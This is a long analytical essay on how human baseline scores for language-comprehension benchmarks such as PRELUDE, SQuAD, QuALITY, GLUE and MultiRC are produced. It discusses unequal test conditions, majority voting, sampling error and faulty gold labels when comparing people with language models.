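The model gave the right answer for a wrong reason on an item about Taishi Ci, a warrior in *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*. In the backstory, the teenage Taishi Ci rescues Wu Anguo, a gate captain from Beihai, who thanks him with a handwritten copy of a famous work on military strategy. The gold label is "contradictory" because the novel portrays both men as fighters with no sign of strategic skill. The model chose that label, but its explanation was that Wu Anguo appears only in a battle at Hulao Pass and has no connection with Beihai. This is wrong because he fights in that battle for Beihai's forces.

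The model's argument is clearly wrong. But the official reason is also an interpretation, since a man with no gift for strategy can still own a book about it. So judging whether a reason is valid can be harder than judging a label, and a contradiction may have several valid reasons.

Yu and colleagues checked the explanations themselves. They do not mention hiding which system wrote each explanation, and they give no figure for agreement between checkers. Someone who knows that a model wrote an explanation, and who already has the official reason in mind, may judge it more strictly than a colleague's. They also checked only the best attempt of selected systems. Bias alone probably doesn't explain the difference between 79% and 47%, and NoCha also found many faulty explanations behind correct labels. But the exact size of the gap is uncertain until people who don't know the source check the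 explanations again.

### The claim about fluid intelligence

Psychologists distinguish fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, from crystallised knowledge, which people acquire through learning. Yu and colleagues call PRELUDE the first test of fluid intelligence conducted entirely in natural language. They argue that because the backstories are new and Deep Research did poorly, nobody can solve the task by looking up existing information, and the reader has to reason to a new conclusion.

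The backstories are new, but judging them requires a great deal of acquired knowledge. Yu and colleagues recruited readers who knew the novels well, and even these readers made mistakes when they forgot details. A low score may therefore mean that a reader did not know the story, did not draw the inference or interpreted a character differently. They suggest that a middle-school pupil who fully understood the story could often judge correctly, but they did not test any pupils of that age.

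Deep Research's result is also weak evidence that PRELUDE measures fluid reasoning. It answered 63% of the items correctly, about as many as several models that had excerpts, and its reasoning accuracy was the highest of any system checked. A failure to find answers on the web shows that the items are hard to look up, but not which ability they measure. To establish that, researchers would need to test whether people who do well on established tests of fluid reasoning also do well on PRELUDE when everyone tested knows the novels equally well.

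### Scores since 2025

No model released in 2026 appears to have a published PRELUDE score. Li's abstract still lists Gemini 2.5 Pro as the best system. The newest results are in *Improving Multi-step RAG with Hypergraph-based Memory for Long-Context Complex Relational Modeling* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), three of whose authors also worked on PRELUDE. Their system searches a novel in several rounds and keeps notes in which a single link can connect any number of characters and events.

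Zhou and colleagues tested the system on 135 items from the English novels. With GPT-4o, it answered 63.0% correctly, four items more than a plain search for similar passages, which scored 60.0%. With Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller model with public weights, the system scored 62.2% and the plain search 52.6%. Zhou and colleagues also relied on excerpts, so nobody seems to have published a score for a model given a whole PRELUDE novel.

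## Who did what to whom: a dispute over the human score

The PRELUDE study compared people who knew a whole novel with models that had only excerpts. Unequal conditions can matter just as much when the text is a sentence or two long. In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2023; published in Scientific Reports in November 2024) asked 400 people and seven language models about short statements of who had kissed, hugged or deceived whom. People did much better, and the researchers concluded that the models did not really understand language. In *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better*, Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave the same questions to 120 new people and got lower human scores than the first study had, especially from those who could not look back at the statement.

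### Forty short statements

In one item, the statement is "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. The gold label is "yes", and the reader only has to turn the second half of the statement from passive to active. In another, the statement is "Steve hugged Molly and Donna was kissed by Molly", and the question is whether anyone kissed Molly. The gold label is "no", because Molly did the kissing.

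Dentella and colleagues deliberately kept the test items simple, using common verbs, names instead of pronouns, clauses joined by "and", and no negation. Half of the 40 items name three people and half name five. In each half, the answer is "yes" for ten items and "no" for the other ten.

Between December 2023 and February 2024, the researchers tested ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 and with GPT-4, Google's Bard and Gemini, and three models with public weights: Llama 2 70B, Falcon 180B and Mixtral. They asked each model every question three times in an open setting, where it could reply at any length, and three times with an instruction to answer in one word. They recorded each model's accuracy and its stability, the share of questions to which it gave the same answer all three times.

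The human participants were native English speakers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. Each answered 20 of the questions three times, with the statement and the question on the same screen. They all replied in one word, even those not told to, while the models often wrote long explanations. Dentella and colleagues scored these explanations leniently. In the one-word setting, they counted only the first relevant part of a reply and ignored any later contradiction.

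People got about 90% of the answers right. Across both settings, GPT-4 averaged 83%, and Llama 2 and Falcon averaged 66%. The other four models did no better than chance, and Bard did worse. Stability ranged from 66% for Bard to 83% for Falcon, while the researchers' statistical analysis implies about 91% for a typical person. A program answering "yes" or "no" at random would give three matching answers only 25% of the time, so even Bard answered fairly consistently, although many of its answers were wrong. The researchers, however, describe the models as wavering considerably.

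Dentella and colleagues anticipated the objection that the best model should represent the group, so they compared GPT-4 with the best people. Of the 400 participants, 51 made no mistakes, while GPT-4 made some. The comparison is not very informative, because it includes only the top eighth of participants, and the other 349 also made mistakes.

### The case against the models

Dentella and colleagues object to treating a high score on a benchmark such as DROP as a sign of general ability, because a general ability should show up in every task that requires it. Someone who knows what "was kissed by" means can apply it to any pair of names and will give the same answer when asked again. If a model answers medical questions well but cannot reliably tell who kissed whom, its success on the harder task probably comes from something other than understanding, such as patterns in its training text.

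In an earlier study of judgements about grammar, *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) argued that models do not get tired or distracted, so their answers should be at least as stable as people's. Critics of such studies had objected that judging whether a sentence is grammatical is a special skill that a model may lack even if it uses language well. The new experiment avoids this objection because chatbots are meant to answer questions about a text.

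Some errors also look unlike human ones. In one statement, John read to himself, Anthony and Franck. Asked whether anyone had read to Franck, Gemini replied that it was impossible to be sure, partly because what John was reading was unknown. Dentella and colleagues suggest that models lack an operation for building the meaning of a sentence from its words and grammar.

This is a strong argument against the claim that these seven models read like people. It is weaker as an explanation of their failures, because a wrong answer does not identify which operation is missing. The researchers also attribute the failures to language modelling as a method. Leivada (2025), one of the original team, wrote in a popular account of the study that reasoning "cannot emerge as a side product of statistical inference". The re-run found two later language models that answered every question correctly, which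 contradicts a claim this broad.

### The same questions without rereading

Rakshit and colleagues suspected that people had scored so well because they could look back and forth between the statement and the question. They split their 120 participants, also from Prolific, into two equal groups. One group saw the statement and question on a single page, as in the original study. The other read the statement first and then the question, and could not go back.

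The table combines their results with those from the original study's one-word setting. The figures for GPT-4 and Falcon come from the preprint of the re-run, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025).

| Reader | Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People, original study | Statement and question together | about 90% |
| People, re-run | Statement and question together | 85.2% |
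| People, re-run | Question after the statement, no rereading | 73.0% |
| GPT-4 | One-word answers | 81% |
| Falcon 180B | One-word answers | 76% |
| o1-mini and GPT-5 | Average of three runs | 100% |

Without rereading, people scored below GPT-4 and Falcon. Falcon ranks above them only if its one-word scores are used. It averaged 66% over both settings, so it got only about 56% of the open questions right. Using the one-word scores is reasonable, since people also answered in one word.

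The group that could reread scored about five points lower than the original participants. Rakshit and colleagues say this is because the original study counted two very easy attention checks, such as whether a red door is red, towards its accuracy figure. Dentella and colleagues say they left these checks out of their analyses. If 5% of the trials had been checks that everyone passed, including them would have raised accuracy only from 85.2% to 85.9%. Practice is another possible reason for the gap, because the original participants saw each question three times and the new ones saw no repeats.

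OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025. Their perfect scores could be partly due to contamination, since the original team had put its statements and the answers online. Rakshit and colleagues wrote new sentences for a separate grammar test to avoid this problem, but they reused the original statements for this one. Still, the test has only 40 short items, and a model that reasons step by step would hardly need to have seen them before to get them all right.

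### The fair match for a model

Rakshit and colleagues think 73.0% is the right human score to compare with ordinary language models. They argue that people normally take in language once, in order, and reread only when they don't understand. On this view, searching a statement for the answer is solving a puzzle, so the 85.2% score should be compared with reasoning models such as o1-mini. They also point out that some models' predictions match how long people take to read each word when they cannot look back.

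But a language model can still draw on every word of the statement when it answers, even though, like a listener, it processes the statement before the question. A person who cannot look back has to remember up to five names and who did what to whom, without knowing which detail will matter. The 73.0% therefore measures memory as well as comprehension. Rakshit and colleagues acknowledge the models' advantage and report both human scores.

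Which human score to use depends on the purpose of the comparison. For a study of how people follow speech, 73.0% may be the more natural figure. To find out whether a model understands a text worse than a person does, both should have the text in front of them, as people did when they set the baselines for SQuAD and MuSiQue. People who could reread the text still beat all seven of the original models. But they led GPT-4 by only about four points, or fewer than two of the 40 questions, and the reasoning models scored higher than they did.

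### Natural inferences marked as errors

Rakshit and colleagues also question the gold labels. In one item, Cleo kisses Alice, and Mary kisses both of them. The question is whether, in this context, Mary was kissed. The gold label is "no", although people who kiss usually get a kiss back. Sixteen of the 40 items are about kissing, hugging or greeting, which people usually do to each other. Participants in both new groups and in the original human data gave the expected answer less often on these items, as did Bard and Gemini, the two weakest models.

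The statement about Cleo leaves open whether anyone kissed Mary. To answer "no", the reader has to assume that it lists everything that happened. This is a sensible assumption for a logic puzzle, but it is still an inference. A reader who expects a kiss to be returned makes a different inference from the same statement. Dentella and colleagues noted that some people might take "kiss" as mutual in the item about Steve, Molly and Donna, and attributed such answers to variation between speakers, but they interpreted the models' errors as a lack of understanding.

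Inferring an extra kiss can produce a wrong answer only if the gold label is "no", and at least one of the kissing items is labeled "yes". The inference could therefore have misled readers on fewer than 16 of the 40 items. Rakshit and colleagues' example of an unfairly marked reply is also not very convincing. Mixtral answered that Mary had been kissed, but it did not suggest that anyone had kissed her back. It reasoned that she was involved in a lot of kissing, which confuses kissing someone with being kissed.

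### Rescoring the open answers

Long answers, unlike one-word replies, need someone to judge them. In the preprint, two coders reviewed the models' open answers and judged that the original study had scored 25% of them wrongly or ungenerously. For the journal version, Rakshit and colleagues replaced this estimate with a larger check. They recruited 350 people to judge all 840 open answers, with at least five judges for each question, and overruled the original score only if at least 80% of the judges disagreed with it. Under this rule, 191 answers (22.7%) changed from wrong to right and 54 (6.4%) from right to wrong. These corrections would raise the models' average accuracy in the open setting by about 16 percentage points.

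Some of the original scores were clearly wrong. Falcon lost a point for replying that Molly had laughed at Andrew, although this is in the statement and matches the gold label. Other scores are debatable. In one statement, Molly saw Mary hugging John, and Mary hugged Molly. When asked whether Molly hugged John, Mixtral replied that there was not enough information. The gold label is "no", but Mixtral's answer is arguably more accurate. Gemini's similar reply about Franck was wrong, because the answer is in that statement.

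The judges were not a reliable authority either. They reached 80% agreement with the original score on 32.7% of the answers and 80% agreement against it on 29.1%, and were too divided to settle the remaining 38%. If five people guessed at random, at least four would contradict the original score about 19% of the time. The judges had to pass an attention check and were surely not all guessing, but people often get these puzzles wrong. The 16 points are therefore a rough estimate, but they do show that the original accuracy figures for open answers depended heavily on who was marking.

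### Probabilities instead of answers

A language model produces text by assigning a probability to each possible next word. Rakshit and colleagues also used these probabilities to test Llama 2. They gave it each statement and question followed by "Yes", then the same text followed by "No", and compared the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned. The right answer had the higher value on all 40 items, but the model got 66% right when it had to write its answers. The two values were closer on items about mutual actions such as kissing, so Llama 2 was less certain on the items where people made more mistakes.

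Suppose the right answer is "No", and a model gives "No" a probability of 4% and "Yes" 3%, with most of the rest on words that would begin a long explanation. Comparing the two probabilities counts this as a correct answer, but the explanation the model writes could still end in a mistake. Comparing probabilities is better for finding out what information a model has extracted from a sentence, while scoring written replies better shows what a user would get. Neither group of researchers measured people by comparing probabilities, so there is no human score to compare with the 100%.

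Dentella and colleagues also began their paper with examples of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 misjudging the grammar of sentences such as "More people have been to Russia than I have", which sounds fine but compares a number of people with a single person. They gave no human scores for these examples. When Rakshit and colleagues asked their 120 participants to rate seven such sentences from 1 to 7, people disagreed with the expected judgement on six of them, using 3.5 as the dividing line. But the midpoint of the scale is 4, and one sentence had an average rating of 3.76, so the correct count is five. Dentella and colleagues had argued that people can see the right answer on reflection, which quick ratings do not test.

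### Replies from the original team

Dentella's group does not seem to have published a reply to the re-run, although Leivada discussed it with Rakshit and colleagues, who thank her in the paper. The group did answer a similar criticism of its earlier grammar study. Jennifer Hu, who later worked on the re-run, and others had reanalysed that study and found that the models' judgements agreed with people's on key constructions. Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that applying different standards to people and models overestimates AI performance.

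That objection applies to the log probabilities, which have no human equivalent, but it applies less well to the rest of the re-run. Treating a "yes" about a kiss as normal variation in a person but as a failure of understanding in a model is also a double standard, and it works against the models. Repeating a question to a chatbot to measure its stability also puts models at a disadvantage. Rakshit and colleagues did not measure stability because a model may take the repetition as a hint that its last answer was wrong, while people in an online experiment see many repeated questions and are less likely to infer anything from them.

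### Sentences that mislead people

The statements about kissing were meant to be easy. Linguists have also studied sentences that people are known to misread, and on these the gap between models and people is usually reversed. In a garden-path sentence, the opening leads the reader to an interpretation that the rest overturns. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", for example, the reader first takes the deer to be what the man hunted.

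Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, showed people such sentences one word at a time, at two words a second, and gave each person five seconds to answer a single test question. On simple questions, such as whether the deer ran into the woods, people scored 95.4%, so they could follow the text at that speed. On questions such as whether the man hunted the deer, they scored 37.0%, while the best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 78%.

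In a second study, *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025), the same three researchers tested people and 31 models on seven kinds of difficult sentence. Both models in the table used little step-by-step reasoning.

| Sentence | Question | Gold label | People | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | Did the man hunt the deer? | No | 13.3% | 49% | 32% |
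| The complex houses married soldiers. | Are there complex houses? | No | 18.5% | 66% | 45% |
| No head injury is too trivial to be ignored. | Can one ignore head injuries? | Yes | 28.0% | 64% | 83% |
| The policeman saw the lights were off. | Did the policeman see the lights? | No | 29.7% | 56% | 45% |
| The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat. | Who did the student like? | The teacher | 32.3% | 98% | 98% |
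| The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain. | Did the barber climb the mountain? | No | 36.9% | 100% | 100% |
| The chef hired last month worked overtime. | Did the chef hire someone? | No | 41.7% | 95% | 65% |

The percentages are based on about 24 to 45 sentences of each kind. People averaged 28.3% overall, and o3 averaged 74.5%. GPT-5 rose from 65.6% to 88.9% with more reasoning, mostly because it did better on garden-path sentences. The models had important advantages because they received the whole sentence and the question together, with worked examples and no time limit. People could not reread, and any answer they gave after five seconds counted as wrong.

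Some of the human errors are also reasonable inferences. If a man was hunting and a deer ran into the woods, he was probably hunting the deer. Amouyal and colleagues write that the accurate answer to whether he was hunting the deer is "Not necessarily", but, like earlier researchers, they count "yes" as wrong and "no" as right. When they removed the garden path by putting the deer first ("The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted"), people's score on such sentences rose only from 13.3% to 19.1%, so the misleading word order cannot have caused most of the errors. Accuracy rose more when the sentence named something less likely to be hunted, such as a child. The gold label is easier to defend for "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly", because a boy who "washed" without an object washed himself.

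Google's Gemma 3 with one billion parameters, a tiny model, averaged 44.4% on this test, above the human score of 28.3%. But most of the questions had two possible answers, so guessing would have scored about 50%. Amouyal and colleagues also gave every model an easier version of each sentence. On the four kinds of garden-path sentence, Gemma scored 40% on the difficult versions and about the same on the easy ones, which suggests it was barely following either.

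## How human scores are produced and how much error they carry

People scored 12 points higher on the questions about who kissed whom when they could look back at the text. Researchers make several other choices like this before publishing a human score. The table shows the choices behind some of the main scores.

| Benchmark | Who answered | Items | Time allowed | How the answers became one score | Human score |
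|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | Online workers | 9,533 | About 24 seconds each, suggested | One worker's answer scored against the others' | 91.2% F1 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Online workers | Whole test set | One minute each, suggested | Most common of about five answers | 89.5% F1 |
| RACE | Online workers | 500 | No stated limit | Share correct, weighted by school level | 73.3% |
| HotpotQA | The question writers | 1,000 | No stated limit | Writer's answer scored against at least three others | 91.4% F1 |
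| MuSiQue | Seven workers who passed a qualifying round | 125 | No stated limit | Most common of three answers | 78.0% F1 |
| DROP | The six designers | 560 | No stated limit | Designers' answers scored against the gold labels | 96.4% F1 |
| QuALITY | Online workers new to the article | 367 | No limit | Majority of three | 93.5% |
| NoCha | One reader for each of six novels | 152 claims | No limit | Single judgements | 97.4% |
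| PRELUDE | Three readers who knew the novels | 100 | No stated limit | Apparently the average of the three | 82% |
| Who kissed whom, re-run | 60 people in each group | 40 | No stated limit | Average | 85.2% with rereading, 73.0% without |

The scores can't be used to tell which benchmark people find hardest, because the readers' roles differed. The readers for DROP had designed the test, most of those for NoCha had written claims for it, and those for RACE were sorting questions by type while they answered. The scores also depend on the number of items and how answers are combined, and these effects are easier to calculate.

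### Sampling error

People's time is expensive, so researchers usually test them on a random sample of the questions. If people answer a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error, a measure of how much the score would vary from sample to sample, is

standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured score will include the true score about 95% of the time. QuALITY's human score of 93.5% on 367 questions has a standard error of √(0.935 × 0.065 ÷ 367), or 1.3 points, so its margin is about ±2.5 points. PRELUDE's human score of 82% on 100 items has a margin of about ±7.5 points, which gives a range of roughly 74% to 90%.

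Models' scores on small samples are uncertain too. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.7% on the same 100 PRELUDE items, with a margin of error of about nine points. People scored 13.3 points higher, and the margin on that difference is about 12 points. The true margin is probably a little smaller, because people and the model answered the same items and both scores are averages. People very likely do better than the model on such items, but the size of the gap is quite uncertain.

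Yu and colleagues report a human score of 82% ±3.9 but do not explain the ±3.9, which a reader could mistake for this margin. For the models, the ± figure seems to describe the variation between three attempts, so for people it is probably the variation between the three readers.

The formula assumes that each question is a separate draw, which is not quite true of QuALITY. Its 367 questions come from only 20 articles, and someone who misunderstands a story may get several questions about it wrong. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the margin by the square root of

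1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of questions per article and *ρ* is the correlation between answers about the same article. With about 18 questions per article and a correlation of only 0.05, QuALITY's margin grows from 2.5 to 3.4 points. NoCha's 152 claims come from just six books, so the problem may be worse there.

F1 scores give partial credit, so they usually vary less than right-or-wrong scores with the same average. The formula therefore gives an upper limit on their margin of error, which is about ±7 points for MuSiQue's 78.0% on 125 questions.

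### What a majority vote adds

Three or more people answered each question in SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue and QuALITY, and the most common answer counted. Voting can raise the score a great deal without anyone reading better. Suppose that each question has two options, that each person is right 85% of the time, and that their errors are independent. A vote of three is correct if all three people are right or exactly two are:

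0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 0.614 + 0.325 ≈ 0.94

If five people each answer 85% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, their majority vote is correct about 97% of the time. If a benchmark reports that vote as the human score, a model with 85% accuracy would be 12 points behind, although it did as well as each person.

In practice, readers' errors are correlated. A misleading sentence tends to mislead several readers in the same way, and people who follow the same instructions share misunderstandings. If a gold label is wrong, careful readers will agree on an answer that is scored as wrong, and adding more readers makes that outcome more certain.

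Tricky questions can have a large effect on a majority-vote score. If a test has 80 ordinary questions and 20 tricky ones, and each person has a 95% chance of getting an ordinary question right and a 45% chance of getting a tricky one right, the average individual score is 85%. A majority vote of three people gets about 99% of the ordinary questions right but only 43% of the tricky ones, for a total of 88%. A vote of five also scores 88%, because it does slightly worse on the tricky questions, which offsets most of its small gain on the ordinary ones.

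QuALITY seems closer to this second case. Its individual workers matched the gold label 91.2% of the time. If their errors were independent, a vote of three would score nearly 98%, but the panel scored 93.5%. Even allowing for how the workers' own answers influenced the gold labels, the vote probably added only a few points.

### Disagreement that a vote hides

Majority voting gives an item the same label whether five annotators split three to two or all agree. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that benchmarks which claim to test human-like thinking should keep the whole range of answers. They recruited 117 people through Prolific and gave them 30 items from each of nine benchmarks, mostly about social situations, morality, humour and other people's beliefs. Participants rated each answer option from 0 to 100 and rated their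 confidence separately.

Participants' answers matched the benchmark's label 69.7% of the time on average. Agreement was highest, at 88%, on simple ethical questions. On a test of whether a remark is supportive, it was 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. That test labels "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as "unsupportive", but participants rated the remark's supportiveness 69 out of 100 on average. Many participants were confident in ratings near the middle of the scale, so a middling rating did not necessarily mean that they were unsure.

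These results don't show that 30% of labels in reading benchmarks are wrong, because Ying and colleagues deliberately chose subjective tasks and used sliders, which encourage middling answers more than a forced choice does. The researchers also accept that matching human errors makes little sense when a question has one correct answer. For example, there is no reason for a model to reproduce a person's miscount of the field goals in a DROP passage.

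Their distinction between two sources of disagreement is useful for reading tests, though. Sometimes the text leaves the answer open, as with the PRELUDE item about whether a 120-year-old fighter is too old for the novel. At other times, people understand the question differently, as when SQuAD workers gave either a city or a building as the home of the Scottish Parliament. Better wording would help with the SQuAD question but not the PRELUDE item.

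### Novices and experts

A human score also depends on what the readers already know. Šuster and Daelemans (2018) built *CliCR*, a set of about 100,000 cloze questions from medical case reports, each with a missing medical term. To get a human score, they had one novice and one expert answer the same 100 questions. The novice had a background in linguistics and little or no medical knowledge, while the expert was trained in both linguistics and medicine. Each question took them about 15 minutes, including reading the report.

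| Reader | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 35% | 53.7% |
| Novice | 31% | 45.1% |
| Best model on F1 | 14.9% | 33.9% |

Šuster and Daelemans report a gap of nearly 20 points between the best human reader, an expert, and the best machine reader. If they had tested only a novice, the gap would have been about 11 points. The expert did better than the novice largely because of questions that required bridging inferences based on medical knowledge, where the expert's F1 was about 10 points higher.

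This is a plausible effect of expertise, but the evidence is weak. With only one reader of each kind, the study can't separate a difference between novices and experts from a difference between two individuals, and the readers were only four questions apart in exact match. The model's score also comes from a different set of questions. Both readers scored low partly because the software generated some unanswerable questions, about 16% by the researchers' count.

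Similar differences appear on tasks that need no medical knowledge. When five linguistics doctoral students voted on whether sentences were grammatical, they scored 71.3, where 100 is perfect agreement with the labels. Online workers scored 66.4 on the same task in *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019).

### Twenty examples or 364,000

Nangia and Bowman were measuring human performance on GLUE, a set of nine tasks about single sentences or pairs of texts. In one, the reader decides whether two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing. Their procedure was the same for every task:

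1. Workers read short instructions and practised on 20 examples with the answers available. Anyone below 65% could not continue.
2. Five workers labelled each of 500 random test items. One task had too few items, so they labelled 145.
3. The most common label counted as the human answer. For a task with ratings on a scale, the researchers took the average.

People averaged 87.1 across the nine tasks, compared with 80.5 for BERT and 83.9 for BigBird, a stronger system built on BERT. Nangia and Bowman called the human score a conservative estimate because the workers had little practice. By July 2019, two months after their paper, a newer system had reached 88.4.

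BigBird's accuracy on the Quora questions was 89.6%, 9 points above the workers' 80.4%, but it had trained on 364,000 labelled pairs and the workers had seen 20. Nangia and Bowman found it hard to write instructions that matched the labels, so BigBird probably learned some of the labellers' habits. To test the effect of training, they gave BERT fewer examples. It scored 77.8% with 1,000 examples, below the workers, and 82.2% with 5,000, above them.

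Nangia and Bowman also compared scores on the items where all five workers agreed. People scored 93.7 and BERT 83.5, so the gap grew from 6.6 points to 10.2. They take this as a sign that unclear instructions had lowered the human scores on some tasks. But the gap would widen somewhat anyway, because people are usually right when they all agree, so selecting for agreement raises the human score. BERT also scored three points higher on these items, which is better evidence that some of the excluded items were unclear or badly labelled.

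### SuperGLUE: choosing tasks by the gap

Models had little room left to improve on GLUE, so Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) assembled eight harder tasks in *SuperGLUE*, including several reading-comprehension sets. They received about 30 proposals from other researchers, removed those with unsuitable licences or formats, and tested both BERT and people on the rest. They then dropped tasks that people found too hard without long training and tasks on which BERT did too well.

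On one rejected task, which asks whether two similar sentences mean the same thing, BERT scored 91.9% and people 84%. On another, which asks whether a search query is well formed, people were six points ahead, but the researchers called the gap "smaller than we were willing to tolerate". Removing tasks with small gaps makes sense for a benchmark meant to leave room for progress, but it makes the published gap of nearly 20 points between people and the best BERT system a poor measure of how far models trailed people in language tasks generally.

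Selection can also exaggerate the gap on the tasks that remain. A measured gap includes sampling error, and a task is more likely to pass the filter if that error favours people. A second human test on new questions would therefore tend to show a smaller gap.

Wang and colleagues measured human scores for four of the eight main tasks themselves, using the procedure from GLUE, and took the other four from earlier papers. Tedeschi and colleagues traced how researchers had obtained each score. The table shows six of the tasks, with the best scores from the five leading systems at the time of their 2023 survey.

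| Task | What the reader does | Items people answered | Pay per hour | People | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answers a yes-or-no question about a passage | 100 of 3,245 | $23.75 | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| COPA | Picks the likelier cause or effect of an event | 100 of 500 | $23.75 | 100 | 99.4 |
| RTE | Decides whether one text implies another | 500 of 3,000 | $17 | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| WiC | Decides whether a word has the same sense in two texts | 300 of 1,400 | not given | 80.0 | 77.7 |
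| ReCoRD | Restores a missing name in a news item | all 10,000 | $3.60 | 91.7 | 96.4 |
| MultiRC | Marks each possible answer true or false | 166 passages | not given | 81.8 | 89.6 |

Tedeschi and colleagues call the unequal test sets the most glaring problem, but it is probably less serious than the others they raise, because a random sample makes the human score less precise without favouring models or people. On BoolQ, the margin of error for 100 questions is about six points, so the best system's lead of 3.4 points may be due to chance. The result doesn't show whether the system or people are better.

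The usual formula fails for COPA. People got all 100 questions right, so it gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that they would make no mistakes on another 100. For a perfect score on *n* questions, a better rule is that the true error rate could be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, which is 3% here. The best system's 99.4% could therefore be above or below what people would score on all 500 questions.

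How human answers are combined can favour people or models. Most of the tasks use a majority vote, but the human score for WiC is an average of individual scores, so people don't get the benefit of voting. WiC is also one of the few tasks on which people still outscored models in 2023.

The effect of pay is harder to assess. Tedeschi and colleagues suggest that $3.60 an hour may have lowered the human score on ReCoRD, which is reasonable. But people scored higher on ReCoRD than on BoolQ, where they earned more than six times as much, and the tasks are too different to separate the effect of pay from that of difficulty. Paying two groups different amounts to answer the same questions would show whether pay affects scores.

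### The human score on MultiRC

MultiRC is the SuperGLUE task closest to the benchmarks in the first table. Each item has a paragraph, a question that requires facts from several sentences, and a list of answer options, any number of which may be correct. The main measure is F1 over the options, which combines the share of options marked true that are correct with the share of correct options that the reader marked true. Marking every option true scores 61.1.

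Four native speakers answered, and their majority vote scored 81.8. Systems later reached 89.6, almost eight points higher. On the stricter measure, which gives credit for a question only if its whole set of answers is right, people scored 51.9% and BERT scored 24.1% in 2019. The group's failure on almost half of the questions suggests a problem with the questions as much as with the readers.

Tedeschi and colleagues found several faulty labels when they read through the data. One paragraph reports that the art collector Cornelius Gurlitt died at 81. For the question about his age, "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" are labeled true, while "81" and "80" are labeled false. A reader who understands the paragraph perfectly will get two of the four options wrong. In another item, "Mass of the object" is labeled true and "The object's mass" is labeled false, so anyone who treats the two alike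 will get one wrong.

Systems trained on thousands of MultiRC's labelled options may pick up patterns in the labels that a careful reader would not guess. It is unknown how much of the eight-point lead comes from this. Tedeschi and colleagues give examples of faults in MultiRC but do not count them, and they looked most closely at tasks with suspiciously low human scores.

The comparison is also flawed because people and the 2023 systems did not answer exactly the same MultiRC questions. Tedeschi and colleagues list MultiRC as one of the three tasks on which people answered the full test set. But its test questions came out in instalments, and Wang and colleagues note that the human score comes from an instalment that is only part of the SuperGLUE test set.

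Tedeschi and colleagues conclude that claims of superhuman performance on these benchmarks have no good basis. They add that the evidence does not show the opposite either, since nobody had tested people and systems under fair conditions.

### What researchers report about their human tests

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, drew on research about measurement and AI evaluation to develop a framework for designing, carrying out and reporting human baselines, which they turned into a checklist. They used the checklist to review 115 human baselines from evaluations of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI systems. They found that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and models reliably.

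*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one stated a time limit.

Kang and colleagues tested 153 people on 960 questions under four conditions. Participants saw the image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and they saw the question either before and after the image or only after it. Average accuracy ranged from 66.9% to 81.0%, and on one benchmark the difference between conditions reached 24 points. Thirteen of twenty models beat the people who saw the image for 80 milliseconds and the question only afterwards, but only six beat those who saw the question beforehand and had unlimited time.

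Reading tests have no real counterpart to an 80-millisecond glimpse. But knowing the question in advance raised accuracy by five points even when people could look for as long as they wanted, so someone who reads a long article with a question in mind may also gain. Few published baselines make it easy to check for such effects.

The next table applies this kind of checklist to two of the reading benchmarks. It follows Wei and colleagues' three stages, and most of its questions come from Tedeschi and colleagues' recommendations for reporting human tests.

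| Stage | Question | QuALITY | PRELUDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Who were the readers? | Online workers new to the article | Three people with backgrounds like the annotators' who knew the novels well |
| Design | Did people and models answer the same items? | No, people answered a random sample | Yes, the same 100 |
| Carrying out | Did both have the same text? | No, most models of 2021 read excerpts | No, models had excerpts, the web or nothing |
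| Carrying out | What were the time and pay? | No time limit; about $16 an hour for the same work in the main collection | Not stated for the human test |
| Reporting | How many people answered each item? | Three | Unclear whether all three readers judged every item |
| Reporting | Does the paper show how individuals did? | No, only the panel's score | Only as an unexplained ±3.9 |

QuALITY does better on the checklist, mainly because Pang and colleagues give enough detail for others to calculate the margin of error. The new readers also rated the questions, and 98.5% of the ratings were "answerable and unambiguous", so faulty questions are unlikely to explain most of the panel's mistakes. In PRELUDE, people and models answered the same items, which allows a more precise comparison.

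Neither paper includes the individual answers, which Tedeschi and colleagues want published for every benchmark. With them, anyone could calculate a single QuALITY reader's score and compare a model's one attempt with that instead of with a vote. Releasing the answers would take almost no extra work, since the researchers must already have them.

### When a human baseline is not worth its cost

Testing people on short texts is fairly cheap. In QuALITY's main collection, workers earned an average of $14.63 for reading an article and answering its 20 questions. At that rate, three readers for each of 20 articles would cost about $880. But halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions and would cost about $3,500. Measuring a score near 90% to within one point requires about 3,500 questions, more than many test sets contain.

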